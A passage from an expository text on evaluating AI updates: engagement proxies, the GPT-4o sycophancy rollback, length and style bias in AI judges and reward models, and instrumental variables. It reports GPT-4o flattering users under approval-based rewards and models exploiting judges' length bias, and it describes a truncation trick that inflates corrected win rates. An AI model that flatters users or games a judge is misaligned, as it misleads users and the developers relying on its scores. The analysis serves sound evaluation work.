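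A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the anchor gives meaning to the other signals. Take 1,000 notifications and assume that users value half of them. Users press the button on 100. All 100 must be among the 500 unvalued notifications, so users press the button on 20% of the notifications they don't value. Of the 300 notifications that users clicked, 24 also drew a press. If clicking doesn't itself change the chance of a press, those 24 are 20% of the clicked notifications without value. There must then be 24 / 0.2 = 120 of these, which leaves 180 that users valued, and

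P(V = 1 | click) = 180 / 300 = 0.6.

Of 100 shared notifications, 2 drew a press, so 10 had no value and P(V = 1 | share) = 0.9. A share is therefore stronger evidence of value than a click, although no user stated what they valued.

On Twitter, clicking does change the chance of a press, because people often open a notification to find out whether they want it. Milli and colleagues therefore drew a causal diagram of more than a dozen behaviours, with arrows into the button from the actions that can lead up to a press. Their method requires three things of the anchor:

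1. Whatever else the user did, the chance of a press depends on value.
2. Pressing the button doesn't influence the other recorded behaviours.
3. Once a user has pressed it, the actions leading up to the press carry no further information about value.

They also needed to know how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. To estimate this, they compared notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm with notifications sent at random, and assumed that users valued half of the first group and none of the second. They call this assumption a rough heuristic. If Twitter had tuned the algorithm to attract clicks, its extra clicks might not indicate extra value.

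When the model was fitted to three days of notification data, the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given a single behaviour, depended heavily on two arrows in the diagram.

| Behaviour | Without arrows from clicking and opening to the button | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourite | 0.67 | 0.95 |
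| Retweet | 0.72 | 0.96 |

With the two arrows left out, a click lowered the estimated probability that the user valued the notification from 0.5 to 0.32. An even simpler version, which treated all behaviours as independent once value is known, gave a probability of −1.19 after a click, and even the full diagram gave −0.07 for users who turned notifications off. A designer can tell from a negative probability that an assumption is wrong. But 0.32 is a possible probability, and the researchers rejected it because they expected a click to raise the probability above 0.5.

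That expectation was also their main test. A standard American handbook on testing lists five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid:

- The recorded items cover the concept.
- People respond for the reasons the designer supposes.
- The parts relate to each other as theory predicts.
- The measure agrees with other measures, such as surveys.
- Using it has good consequences.

Milli and colleagues discuss all five but test only the third, the relations among the parts. They had a sound behavioural reason for adding the arrows, but they looked for that reason because the first results seemed wrong. A diagram revised until it gives the expected ranking may still fail to measure value. Because they assumed the starting value of 0.5, their figures are better for ranking behaviours than for estimating how many notifications people value.

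The anchor can be wrong in two ways. First, users may press the button on notifications they valued. If 20 of the 100 presses in the simplified calculation were of this kind, the correct figure for clicks would be 0.67 instead of 0.60. The figure for shares would be 1.17, which would alert the designer because a probability cannot exceed 1. The second error is more dangerous. Users may press the button unusually rarely on some kinds of notification they don't value. Suppose that users reply to 100 notifications, many of them in anger, and on reflection value only 40. Because they are caught up in the quarrel, they press the button on just 3 of the other 60, when the usual rate would give 12 presses. The calculation then infers 3 / 0.2 = 15 unvalued notifications. It therefore puts the probability of value at 0.85 when it is really 0.40, and more data would make that estimate more precise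 without correcting it.

### Utility gains that engagement hardly registers

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, ask whether a platform could raise utility without measuring it. They study this with a stylised mathematical model and simulations, without data from real users.

In the model, a platform shows each user two items per visit. Popular items have an average value of 1 for everybody. Niche items are worth a lot to a small group of fans and −1 to everyone else, and average zero across users. A user picks whichever item appeals most, or neither, and engagement is how often the user picks something. If there are few enough fans, the platform maximizes engagement by always showing two popular items. The alternative policy starts with one popular and one niche item, then switches to two popular ones for users whose choices suggest they aren't fans.

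The engagement lost to this exploration depends on how much weight the platform gives to future visits. If each visit counts 99% as much as the one before, the alternative policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. If only the present visit counts, the policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%.

The large utility gain comes from the assumption about fans. With two popular items, average utility per visit is ln(1 + 2e), or about 1.86. If 1% of users are fans, niche content is worth 99 to each of them in the model. Serving them adds nearly one unit to the average across all users, an increase of a little over half. Everyone else loses slightly while the platform finds out what they like. The result therefore depends on the fans' enjoyment being enormous, and on accepting that their gains outweigh the small losses of the other 99%. Real platforms may be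 quite different. Still, the model shows that two policies with almost the same engagement can differ greatly in utility, so a developer who always releases the version with higher engagement could reject the better one over a tiny difference in engagement.

### Approval signals and the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had looked good on several measures. The A/B test measures, including thumbs up and down, all depend on whether users like the answers, so flattery could raise them all.

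According to OpenAI, the update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards used in training, so thumbs data helped both to train the model and to evaluate it. The company believes that this addition and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment isolating the effect of the new reward.

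A thumbs-down could be a misleading anchor for a method like the one at Twitter when an assistant flatters its users. OpenAI remarks that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users who believe the flattery have no reason to press it. They would rarely complain, just as the angry repliers rarely pressed "See less often", and the method would lead researchers to conclude that they valued the assistant's answers.

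OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. The testers who felt that something was off were mostly concerned about tone and style. Their impressions were useful because they were judging the model's general behaviour, not just whether an answer pleased them. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches based on such impressions even when A/B tests look good. But expert taste isn't a measure of welfare either, because the testers compared the model with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, and a user might disagree with those principles.

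OpenAI said in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

### When the welfare measure is itself a proxy

Long-term satisfaction is also a score, and someone can be content for years with bad advice. A sceptic could therefore ask for evidence that satisfaction tracks welfare, then for evidence that this new evidence tracks welfare, and so on indefinitely.

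A randomised comparison does not need a perfect measure of welfare. The measured effect of an update equals its true effect plus any change it causes in the measurement error. If users of both versions overstate their satisfaction by one point, the difference between the versions is still correct. The developer therefore needs to ask only whether the update could change the measure without changing welfare. A satisfaction survey is probably good enough for an update that makes answers load faster, but it is a poor choice for one that makes the assistant warmer, because warmth could raise reported satisfaction without raising welfare.

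Using several measures helps if their errors have different causes. Suppose an update lowers welfare by 0.2 points, but its flattery adds 0.5 to every measure of approval. Thumbs ratings, star ratings and side-by-side preferences would each show a gain of 0.3, and so would the average of thirty such measures. A bigger sample or a better model of the same signals would not correct the error. A follow-up on how users' decisions turned out, which flattery doesn't affect, would show a loss of about 0.2. The developer can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong. If the developer also knows the direction of each error, the measures can give upper and lower bounds on the true effect, much as Bernheim's $3 and $5 do. Approval probably overstates the benefit of a flattering tutor, while a test of unaided skill may understate it because it leaves out enjoyment and time saved. A gain on both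 would be convincing evidence that welfare rose, but if one showed a gain and the other a loss, the developer still wouldn't know whether it had.

Measures can also disagree because welfare has several parts. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Deactivation raised their reported well-being but reduced their knowledge of the news, and no statistical method can determine how to weigh one against the other. Participants also valued Facebook less afterwards, perhaps because they had lost the habit or because they had learned that life without it was better than they expected. If they had learned this, their earlier valuations were like Norma's choice of box.

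Asking users later gives them time to find out how good an answer was. A man whose assistant called his business plan brilliant can judge that praise better after a year of trading. But users never find out about some consequences. A patient who follows poor advice and recovers slowly cannot tell how quickly he would have recovered otherwise, although a comparison of randomised groups could show the difference.

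Delay also gives people time to leave. Suppose that after three months, 80% of the people given the old version still use it and rate it 7 on average, while 60% of those given the new version still use it and rate it 7.5. Those who left either version would have rated it 4. In a survey of the remaining users, the new version scores half a point higher, but across everyone who started, the old version averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4 and the new one averages 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.1. To avoid this error, the developer has to follow up everyone in the original groups, including the people who quit.

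## How much of a score gain comes from length or style rather than quality?

A developer can find out which features of the answers raised the score before any outcome data arrive. If an update raises the score from an AI judge by two points and also doubles the length of the answers, part of the gain may come from the judge's bias toward long answers. **Mediation analysis** divides the effect of a cause among the paths through which it acts. Here the cause is the update, the effect is the change in score, and the mediator is length or another feature of style.

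### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let *z* be 1 for the new version of a system and 0 for the old one. M(z) is the length of version z's answer to a prompt, and S(z, m) is the score that answer would get if it had length m. Four averages over prompts describe the update.

| Effect | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[S(1, M(1)) − S(0, M(0))] | The score gain that an ordinary test measures |
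| Controlled direct effect | E[S(1, m) − S(0, m)] | The gain if both versions wrote answers of length m |
| Natural direct effect | E[S(1, M(0)) − S(0, M(0))] | The gain if each new answer kept the old answer's length |
| Natural indirect effect | E[S(1, M(1)) − S(1, M(0))] | The further gain when the new answers go to their own length |

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. The controlled direct effect can be different for every value of m.

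Suppose a judge gives the old version 5 points plus 0.2 for each paragraph of detail. It gives the new version 6 points plus 0.5 for each paragraph, because the details are more accurate. The old version writes one paragraph and the new one writes three, so the score rises from 5.2 to 7.5, a total effect of 2.3. With only one paragraph, the new version would have scored 6.5, so the natural direct effect is 6.5 − 5.2 = 1.3 and the natural indirect effect, through length, is 7.5 − 6.5 = 1.0. But if both versions wrote three paragraphs, their scores would differ by 7.5 − 5.6 = 1.9, which leaves only 0.4 for length. Length accounts for 43% of the gain on the first calculation and 17% on the second. The two would agree if each paragraph added the same number of points in both versions.

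S(1, M(0)), the score the new version's answer would get if it were as long as the old version's, is hard to measure. It combines potential outcomes from both versions, so nobody could observe its equivalent in medicine. A developer can get closer by running the old version, counting the words in its answer and asking the new version for an answer of that length. But this instruction may change more than the length. For example, a model that has to explain a tax rule in 50 words may leave out an exception.

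### Assumptions about confounders

Developers usually estimate these effects from ordinary answers, without such instructions. They then have to assume that

1. no unmeasured confounder affects both which version answers and the score;
2. no unmeasured confounder affects both which version answers and the length;
3. no unmeasured confounder affects both the length and the score of a version's answers;
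4. the update does not change any common cause of length and score.

The controlled direct effect requires the first and third assumptions, and the natural effects require all four. Running both versions on the same prompts satisfies the first two. The third can fail because hard prompts tend to get long answers and low scores, but the developer knows the prompts and can adjust for their difficulty.

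The fourth is the most likely to fail when a system really improves. Suppose an update makes an assistant write out its reasoning on half of all prompts. Those answers become 200 words longer, and they score two points higher because they are more often correct. Nothing changes on the other half, and the judge's scores don't depend on length. The average gain is one point, all of it from better reasoning. But a regression of the score gain on the extra length fits a line through (0 words, 0 points) and (200 words, 2 points), so it predicts no gain at equal length, and the developer would wrongly attribute the whole gain to length.

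Adding written-out reasoning to the regression doesn't help, because it then accounts for the gain and the estimated direct effect of the update is still zero. If reasoning and length don't always go together, statisticians can recover the controlled direct effect with methods that adjust for reasoning in a separate step. Estimating the natural effects requires stronger assumptions.

### Why the corrected gain can still mislead

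In the earlier example of quality and padding, each unit of padding raised the score by 0.5 and lowered the outcome by 0.2. Update A added four units of padding, so 0.5 × 4 = 2 points of its three-point score gain came through padding, and the other point came through quality. Quality and padding don't interact in this example, so the direct effect is one point whatever amount of padding the analyst holds fixed.

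| Update | Score gain | Gain with padding held fixed | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: better and longer answers | +3 | +1 | +0.2 |
| B: longer answers only | +2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| C: better answers only | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The correction is useful for update B, which no longer looks like an improvement. But it makes A and C look equally good, although C helps users five times as much. It removes the points that the judge added for padding but doesn't subtract the harm that padding does. To subtract that harm, the developer would have to know that each unit of padding lowers users' welfare by 0.2, which requires outcome data of the kind used to calibrate a judge.

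Correcting for length can also understate the benefit to users. If the extra text were worked examples that improved the outcome by 0.3 per unit, update A would help users by 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, and the corrected gain of one point would be less than half of that. Holding length fixed lets a developer measure how the score depends on length, but not whether users need the extra text.

### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

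A 2024 method applies this correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction, and an AI judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's creators had not corrected for length because people showed biases similar to the judge's on the answers the creators analysed. But after the benchmark became a public leaderboard, it became clear that developers could raise a model's win rate considerably by making its answers wordier.

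Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treated length as an unwanted mediator and fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ],

where logistic(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). The first term compares the tested model *m* with the baseline *b*. In the second, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers and *s* is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so the first extra paragraph matters more than the tenth. The third term allows for some instructions being harder than others. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the second term to zero, as if every pair of answers had the same length, and average the predicted probabilities.

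For example, suppose a model has a first term of −0.2 and a φ of 1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on an instruction where the third term is zero. The length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, so the predicted win rate is logistic(0.56), or 64%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so the model appears to beat the baseline only because it writes more.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told several models either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information or to answer in as much detail as possible. They thought a good measure should not change much with these instructions.

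| Model | Raw win rate, concise | Raw win rate, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |

The correction shrank GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10 and nearly eliminated Mixtral's. The older GPT-4's range fell from 13.8 points to 12.2, although 12.2 points is a much smaller share of its corrected win rate than 13.8 was of its uncorrected one. Part of the remaining range may reflect real differences in quality, because a model that has to be brief can leave out things the reader wanted.

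The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The older GPT-4 rose 20 places, while several open models tuned on preference data fell eight. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

A developer can deliberately break the third assumption by taking weak GPT-4 outputs and cutting each one to a few characters unless it is much better than the baseline's output and about as long. Only the good answers then keep their normal length, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a very high win rate at equal length. With this trick, a raw win rate of 3.7% became a corrected rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value. This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

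Their other test compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, with a p-value of 0.07, so the rise could be due to chance. More importantly, Arena records which answer people prefer on sight, not how they fare afterwards. Dubois and colleagues call it a silver standard and note that its voters may focus on surface features. If voters also like long answers, agreement with their votes is weak evidence that a method removes length bias. The correlation may have risen because the AI judge had favoured length even more than the voters did.

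### What leaderboards do now

LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Arena, introduced a similar correction to the votes, called "style control", in August of that year. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains that the ordinary Arena score comes from a logistic regression that gives each model a coefficient for its strength. Style control adds coefficients for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The researchers divide each length difference by the two answers' combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20 / 60, or 0.33.

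Length was the dominant style factor. With style controlled, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is observational and that written-out reasoning could make answers both longer and better, which would violate the fourth assumption described above. They planned randomised trials of length and formatting to address this.

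LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and how positive an answer sounds to the list of features corrected for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. LMArena, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Publishing both is sensible because people may have good reasons to want well-formatted answers, and no regression can determine whether that preference should count.

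Some of the newer adjustments are less debatable. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began counting votes in May 2026 from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term to correct for each bias. An answer's position on the screen is not part of the answer, so correcting for it removes nothing a user could value. Length and loading time depend on the model, so correcting for them could remove something users value, such as a faster answer.

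In June 2026 Arena also launched a leaderboard for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It uses signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval, rather than relying only on preference votes. These signals depend less on an answer's appearance, but a good score still doesn't guarantee that the user benefited, since a user may download a report and later find that it is wrong.

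### Do longer answers deserve higher scores?

Critics of length correction argue that longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that prefers them may be right. Hu, Song and colleagues split an answer's quality into two parts in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024). "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

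Length alone did not raise the win rate when the researchers tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo's answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Pasting the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Asking for thorough coverage of the relevant points raised the win rate, while asking for brevity lowered it. An instruction to give detailed, relevant and logical answers raised the win rate from 50% to 70%.

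Hu and colleagues designed AdapAlpaca to stop a model from gaining merely by writing more. It keeps reference answers of several lengths, and the judge compares each new answer with a reference of similar length. They used it to test models trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a model to favour the answers people or judges prefer. The training still improved win rates when lengths matched, but by less than on the ordinary benchmark, so longer answers had inflated the gain measured there.

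Matching compares both answers at roughly the new model's length, while the AlpacaEval correction estimates the result at the baseline's length. As the paragraph example showed, the results can differ when the value of extra text depends on which model wrote it. Neither comparison can show that the extra length was worth reading. Two 600-word essays can be equally informative when the user needed one sentence. Unpredictable text can also contain a lot of information irrelevant to the user's problem.

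Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, avoid some of this difficulty by choosing prompts where a short answer is clearly enough. For each of 304 prompts, they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear, then counted how many more characters each model used. If "Canberra" is enough and a model writes 208 characters, the excess is 200. Across 76 models, the typical excess varied by a factor of about ten. Developers can use this to measure padding separately from useful length, but only for simple requests. Borisov and colleagues also did not measure whether excess text burdens readers; they cite other studies for that claim.

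### Rewriting an answer twice

A regression on existing answers can confuse the effect of length with the effects of other features that go along with it. Researchers can instead change one feature of an answer and measure how the score changes. For example, they can ask a language model to shorten the answer and change nothing else. Language models tend to make other improvements too, so the rewritten answer may also have better grammar or cleaner formatting. The difference in score then includes the effect of these unintended changes.

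Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, address this by rewriting twice. They presented the method at the machine learning conference ICML and used it on reward models. To measure the effect of length on a long answer,

1. rewrite the long answer as a short one;
2. rewrite that short answer as a long one again;
3. subtract the short rewrite's score from the long rewrite's score.

The comparison leaves out the original answer's score. The other two answers have both been through the rewriter, so its tidying affects both scores and cancels out. If the original answer is short, the order of the rewrites is reversed. Averaging the difference between the two scores over many answers gives the average effect of length on the score.

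A test with planted typos shows why the second rewrite matters. Reber and colleagues measured whether starting a film review with a vowel changes the reward it gets from a reward model, which it should not. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. The second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also got −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from a single rewrite and from simple averages moved further from zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

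RATE assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature being studied. The first assumption holds for typo corrections if the rewriter makes them both when lengthening and when shortening an answer. It is harder to satisfy when studying length, because a longer answer needs more content. If the rewriter adds useful facts when lengthening and cuts them when shortening, RATE will attribute the value of those facts to length. The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model penalizes poor grammar more in long answers than in short ones. Reber and colleagues say that judging whether rewrites are good enough is ultimately subjective.

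Across several leading reward models, simple comparisons of long and short answers gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. The RATE paper suggests that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One reward model, designed to remove the length bias of another, improved on it less than simple averages suggested and may also have started to penalise complexity. These results don't contradict the large swings on AlpacaEval, because that benchmark used a different kind of judge, and asking a model to be concise or detailed changes the content of its answers as well as their length.

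RATE measures how much length affects the score. To find how much of an update's gain came through length, the developer also needs to know how much longer the update made the answers. In the padding example, each extra unit of length adds 0.5 points and update A made the answers four units longer, so it gained two points through padding.

### Judges with different tastes

A correction made for one AI judge may be wrong for another. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but without new facts, so an impartial judge would call the pair a tie. He measured length bias as the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. He calculated a similar figure for pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown,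 the notation that produces headings, bold text and lists.

| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Across 50 pairs, −0.12 means Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could be chance unless most of its other verdicts were ties. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama is too large to dismiss as chance. Subtracting points for length from every judge's scores would bring Llama's closer to neutral but push Claude Sonnet 4's further towards short answers. Correcting only for length would also leave Claude Sonnet 4's strong preference for markdown unchanged.

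Soumik also tested whether the judges could recognise useful length. He used 25 other pairs, each containing a complete answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, including the two that had not favoured filler. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to settle how much readers like formatting, and a single language model wrote all the filler. The judges also date from 2024 and 2025, so a developer would have to repeat the test on the judge it uses.

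### Correcting the reward model itself

Biases in a reward model matter more than biases in a leaderboard, because training passes them on to the systems that people use. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) try to remove a reward model's biases without retraining it. They look for the neurons in the model whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the question. They then hold these neurons at their median values when the model compares two answers. The resulting difference in reward is an estimate of the controlled direct effect, with the neurons as the mediator.

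Silencing neurons that correlate with length produced only small improvements on a benchmark of human-checked preferences. For one reward model, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0% when the better answer was shorter. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each character raised that accuracy to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% when the better answer was longer. Silencing neurons avoided that loss, but the per-character penalty had better accuracy overall. A neuron that correlates with length may also carry information about quality, so silencing it may remove more than the bias.

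The method did better when the researchers used reward models to choose training data for other models. With one reward model, the method raised the trained Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. But an AI judge decided the wins, so the higher rates show closer agreement with that judge and not necessarily any benefit to users.

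*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward model's training data. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other training pairs match two answers with an unrelated question and are labeled "tie". Neither answer is relevant, so the reward model learns not to prefer one for features such as length or formatting. Developers therefore don't need to list every superficial feature in advance.

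This training raised average accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark by up to 5.4%. It assumes that only the attributes on the language model's list determine true quality. Suppose the list omits clear layout, but a patient is less likely to miss a dose of her medicine when the instructions are laid out as numbered steps. A reward model trained to ignore layout would then be harder to manipulate but would still undervalue the layout that helps her.

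## When can instrumental variables show whether raising the score helps users?

Length correction shows where a score gain came from, but not whether users benefited. Comparing users with high and low scores doesn't show that either, because an unmeasured confounder may affect both the score and the outcome. An **instrument** is a source of variation that shifts one variable and can affect the outcome only through that variable. With a valid instrument, an analyst can estimate the variable's effect on the outcome without measuring the confounders.

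### Inviting people to try an AI tool

Suppose a university gives 2,000 students access to an AI tutor and emails an invitation to a random half of them. Students who aren't invited can still use the tutor. There are three kinds of students, and the university cannot tell them apart.

| Students | Share | Use the tutor | Mark without it | Mark with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 20% | Always | 70 | 72 |
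| Persuadable | 30% | Only if invited | 60 | 65 |
| Uninterested | 50% | Never | 56 | 57 |

Students who use the tutor average 69 and the rest average about 57. Most of that 12-mark gap arises because keen students would have done well anyway. Comparing students by invitation avoids the problem. Half of the invited students use the tutor, and the invited group averages 61.9. Of the others, 20% use it, and that group averages 60.4. The **ratio estimator** divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the variable it shifts:

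[E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0)] / [E(S | Z = 1) − E(S | Z = 0)] = (61.9 − 60.4) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 5 marks.

Here Z is 1 for invited students and S is use of the tutor, but S could also be a score. The estimate depends on four conditions:

- **Relevance:** the invitation changes how many students use the tutor.
- **Independence:** the invitation is unrelated to everything else that affects marks, which random assignment ensures.
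- **Exclusion:** the invitation affects marks only by changing who uses the tutor.
- **Monotonicity:** the invitation doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have used the tutor.

The university can check relevance directly, but exclusion and monotonicity are largely matters of judgement. Suppose the email also contains study tips that raise the marks of everyone who gets it by 0.6. The difference between the groups then rises from 1.5 to 2.1 marks. Dividing by 0.3 turns the error of 0.6 marks into an error of 2, so the estimate rises from 5 to 7.

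When monotonicity fails, the estimate can miss a benefit completely. Suppose the invitation leads 40% of students to use the tutor, and they gain 2 marks each, but it deters another 10%, who would have gained 8 marks each. Use rises by 30 percentage points, but the average mark changes by 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 0. The estimate is therefore zero, even though the tutor helps everyone who uses it.

Even when all four conditions hold, the five marks are the average gain for the persuadable students only. The average gain across all students would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.4 marks. Five is the right figure for a university deciding whether to send the same invitation next year, but 2.4 is right for one considering making the tutor compulsory.

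**Two-stage least squares** is a more general way to do the calculation. The analyst first uses the instrument to predict S, which gives predicted use of 50% for invited students and 20% for the others, and then fits a line relating marks to predicted use. The line passes through (0.2, 60.4) and (0.5, 61.9), so its slope is again 5. With one instrument, the method gives the same estimate as the ratio, but it can also combine several instruments or estimate the effects of several variables at once.

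When S is a number, such as exercises completed, the ratio gives more weight to people whose S the instrument changes more. In the earlier tutor example, an update added one exercise a week on average but lowered every pupil's mark by 1.5. The ratio is therefore −1.5 marks per exercise, which correctly describes the update's effect, even though an extra exercise raised the average pupil's mark by 0.5. The two figures differ because the update broke monotonicity: it led struggling pupils to do fewer exercises, so the ratio gives them negative weight.

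### Genetic variants that raise HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. This made HDL an attractive surrogate for drug developers, but confounders such as exercise might have explained the association. Children inherit genetic variants from their parents more or less at random, so a variant that raises HDL can serve as an instrument, much like the invitation to use the tutor. Using genes as instruments is called **Mendelian randomisation**.

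*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) used a variant of the gene LIPG that about 2.6% of people carry. Carriers had HDL levels about 0.29 standard deviations higher than other people, but did not differ significantly in blood pressure, weight, LDL ("bad") cholesterol or triglycerides, another kind of blood fat. In observational data, each standard deviation increase in HDL was associated with 38% lower odds of heart attack (an odds ratio of 0.62). If that association were causal, the odds ratio for carriers should have been about 0.87 (0.62 to the power 0.29). In 20,913 people who had had heart attacks and 95,407 who had not, the odds ratio for carriers was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11.

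A second instrument, which combined 14 variants, gave an odds ratio of 0.93 per standard deviation of HDL, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.26. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to LDL cholesterol. The odds ratio per standard deviation was 2.13 in the genetic estimate and 1.54 in the observational one, so the method could detect a harmful effect that other evidence had already suggested.

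The result depended heavily on which variants were used. Voight and colleagues tested 15 HDL variants individually, and six that raised HDL were associated with fewer heart attacks. But all six also changed LDL cholesterol or triglycerides, so they might have protected the heart by a path other than HDL, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

Drug trials supported the genetic results. According to *CANHEART*, extended-release niacin and drugs that raised HDL by blocking a protein called CETP consistently failed to improve patients' outcomes in several large trials.

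However, a later study did not replicate the result for the LIPG variant. The original interval had only just excluded the predicted odds ratio of 0.87. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, examined the same variant in 122,733 people with coronary artery disease and 424,528 without it. They found an odds ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.95, which includes the predicted value. They then compared the LIPG variant with variants of two other genes that raise HDL.

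| Instrument | Odds ratio for coronary disease per standard deviation of HDL | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIPG variant | 0.64 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| Two LCAT variants | 1.28 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Six LIPC variants | 1.28 | 1.13 to 1.44 |

Higher HDL seems to go with less disease when the LIPG variant raises it, but with more disease when variants in LCAT or LIPC do. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the HDL level is a proxy for the removal of cholesterol from artery walls. The LIPG variant may improve that removal, while the other variants load more cholesterol into HDL particles without improving removal.

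Other analyses estimate an average effect over many variants while adjusting for the variants' effects on other blood fats. Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014), in *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, used 185 variants and concluded that HDL might be protective after all. Thomas and colleagues got an average odds ratio of 0.86. They see no conflict with the failed drug trials, because the average covers hundreds of biological mechanisms and a drug acts through only a few. A company with a new HDL drug would need to know which of these mechanisms its drug acts through.

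### Updates that give different ratios

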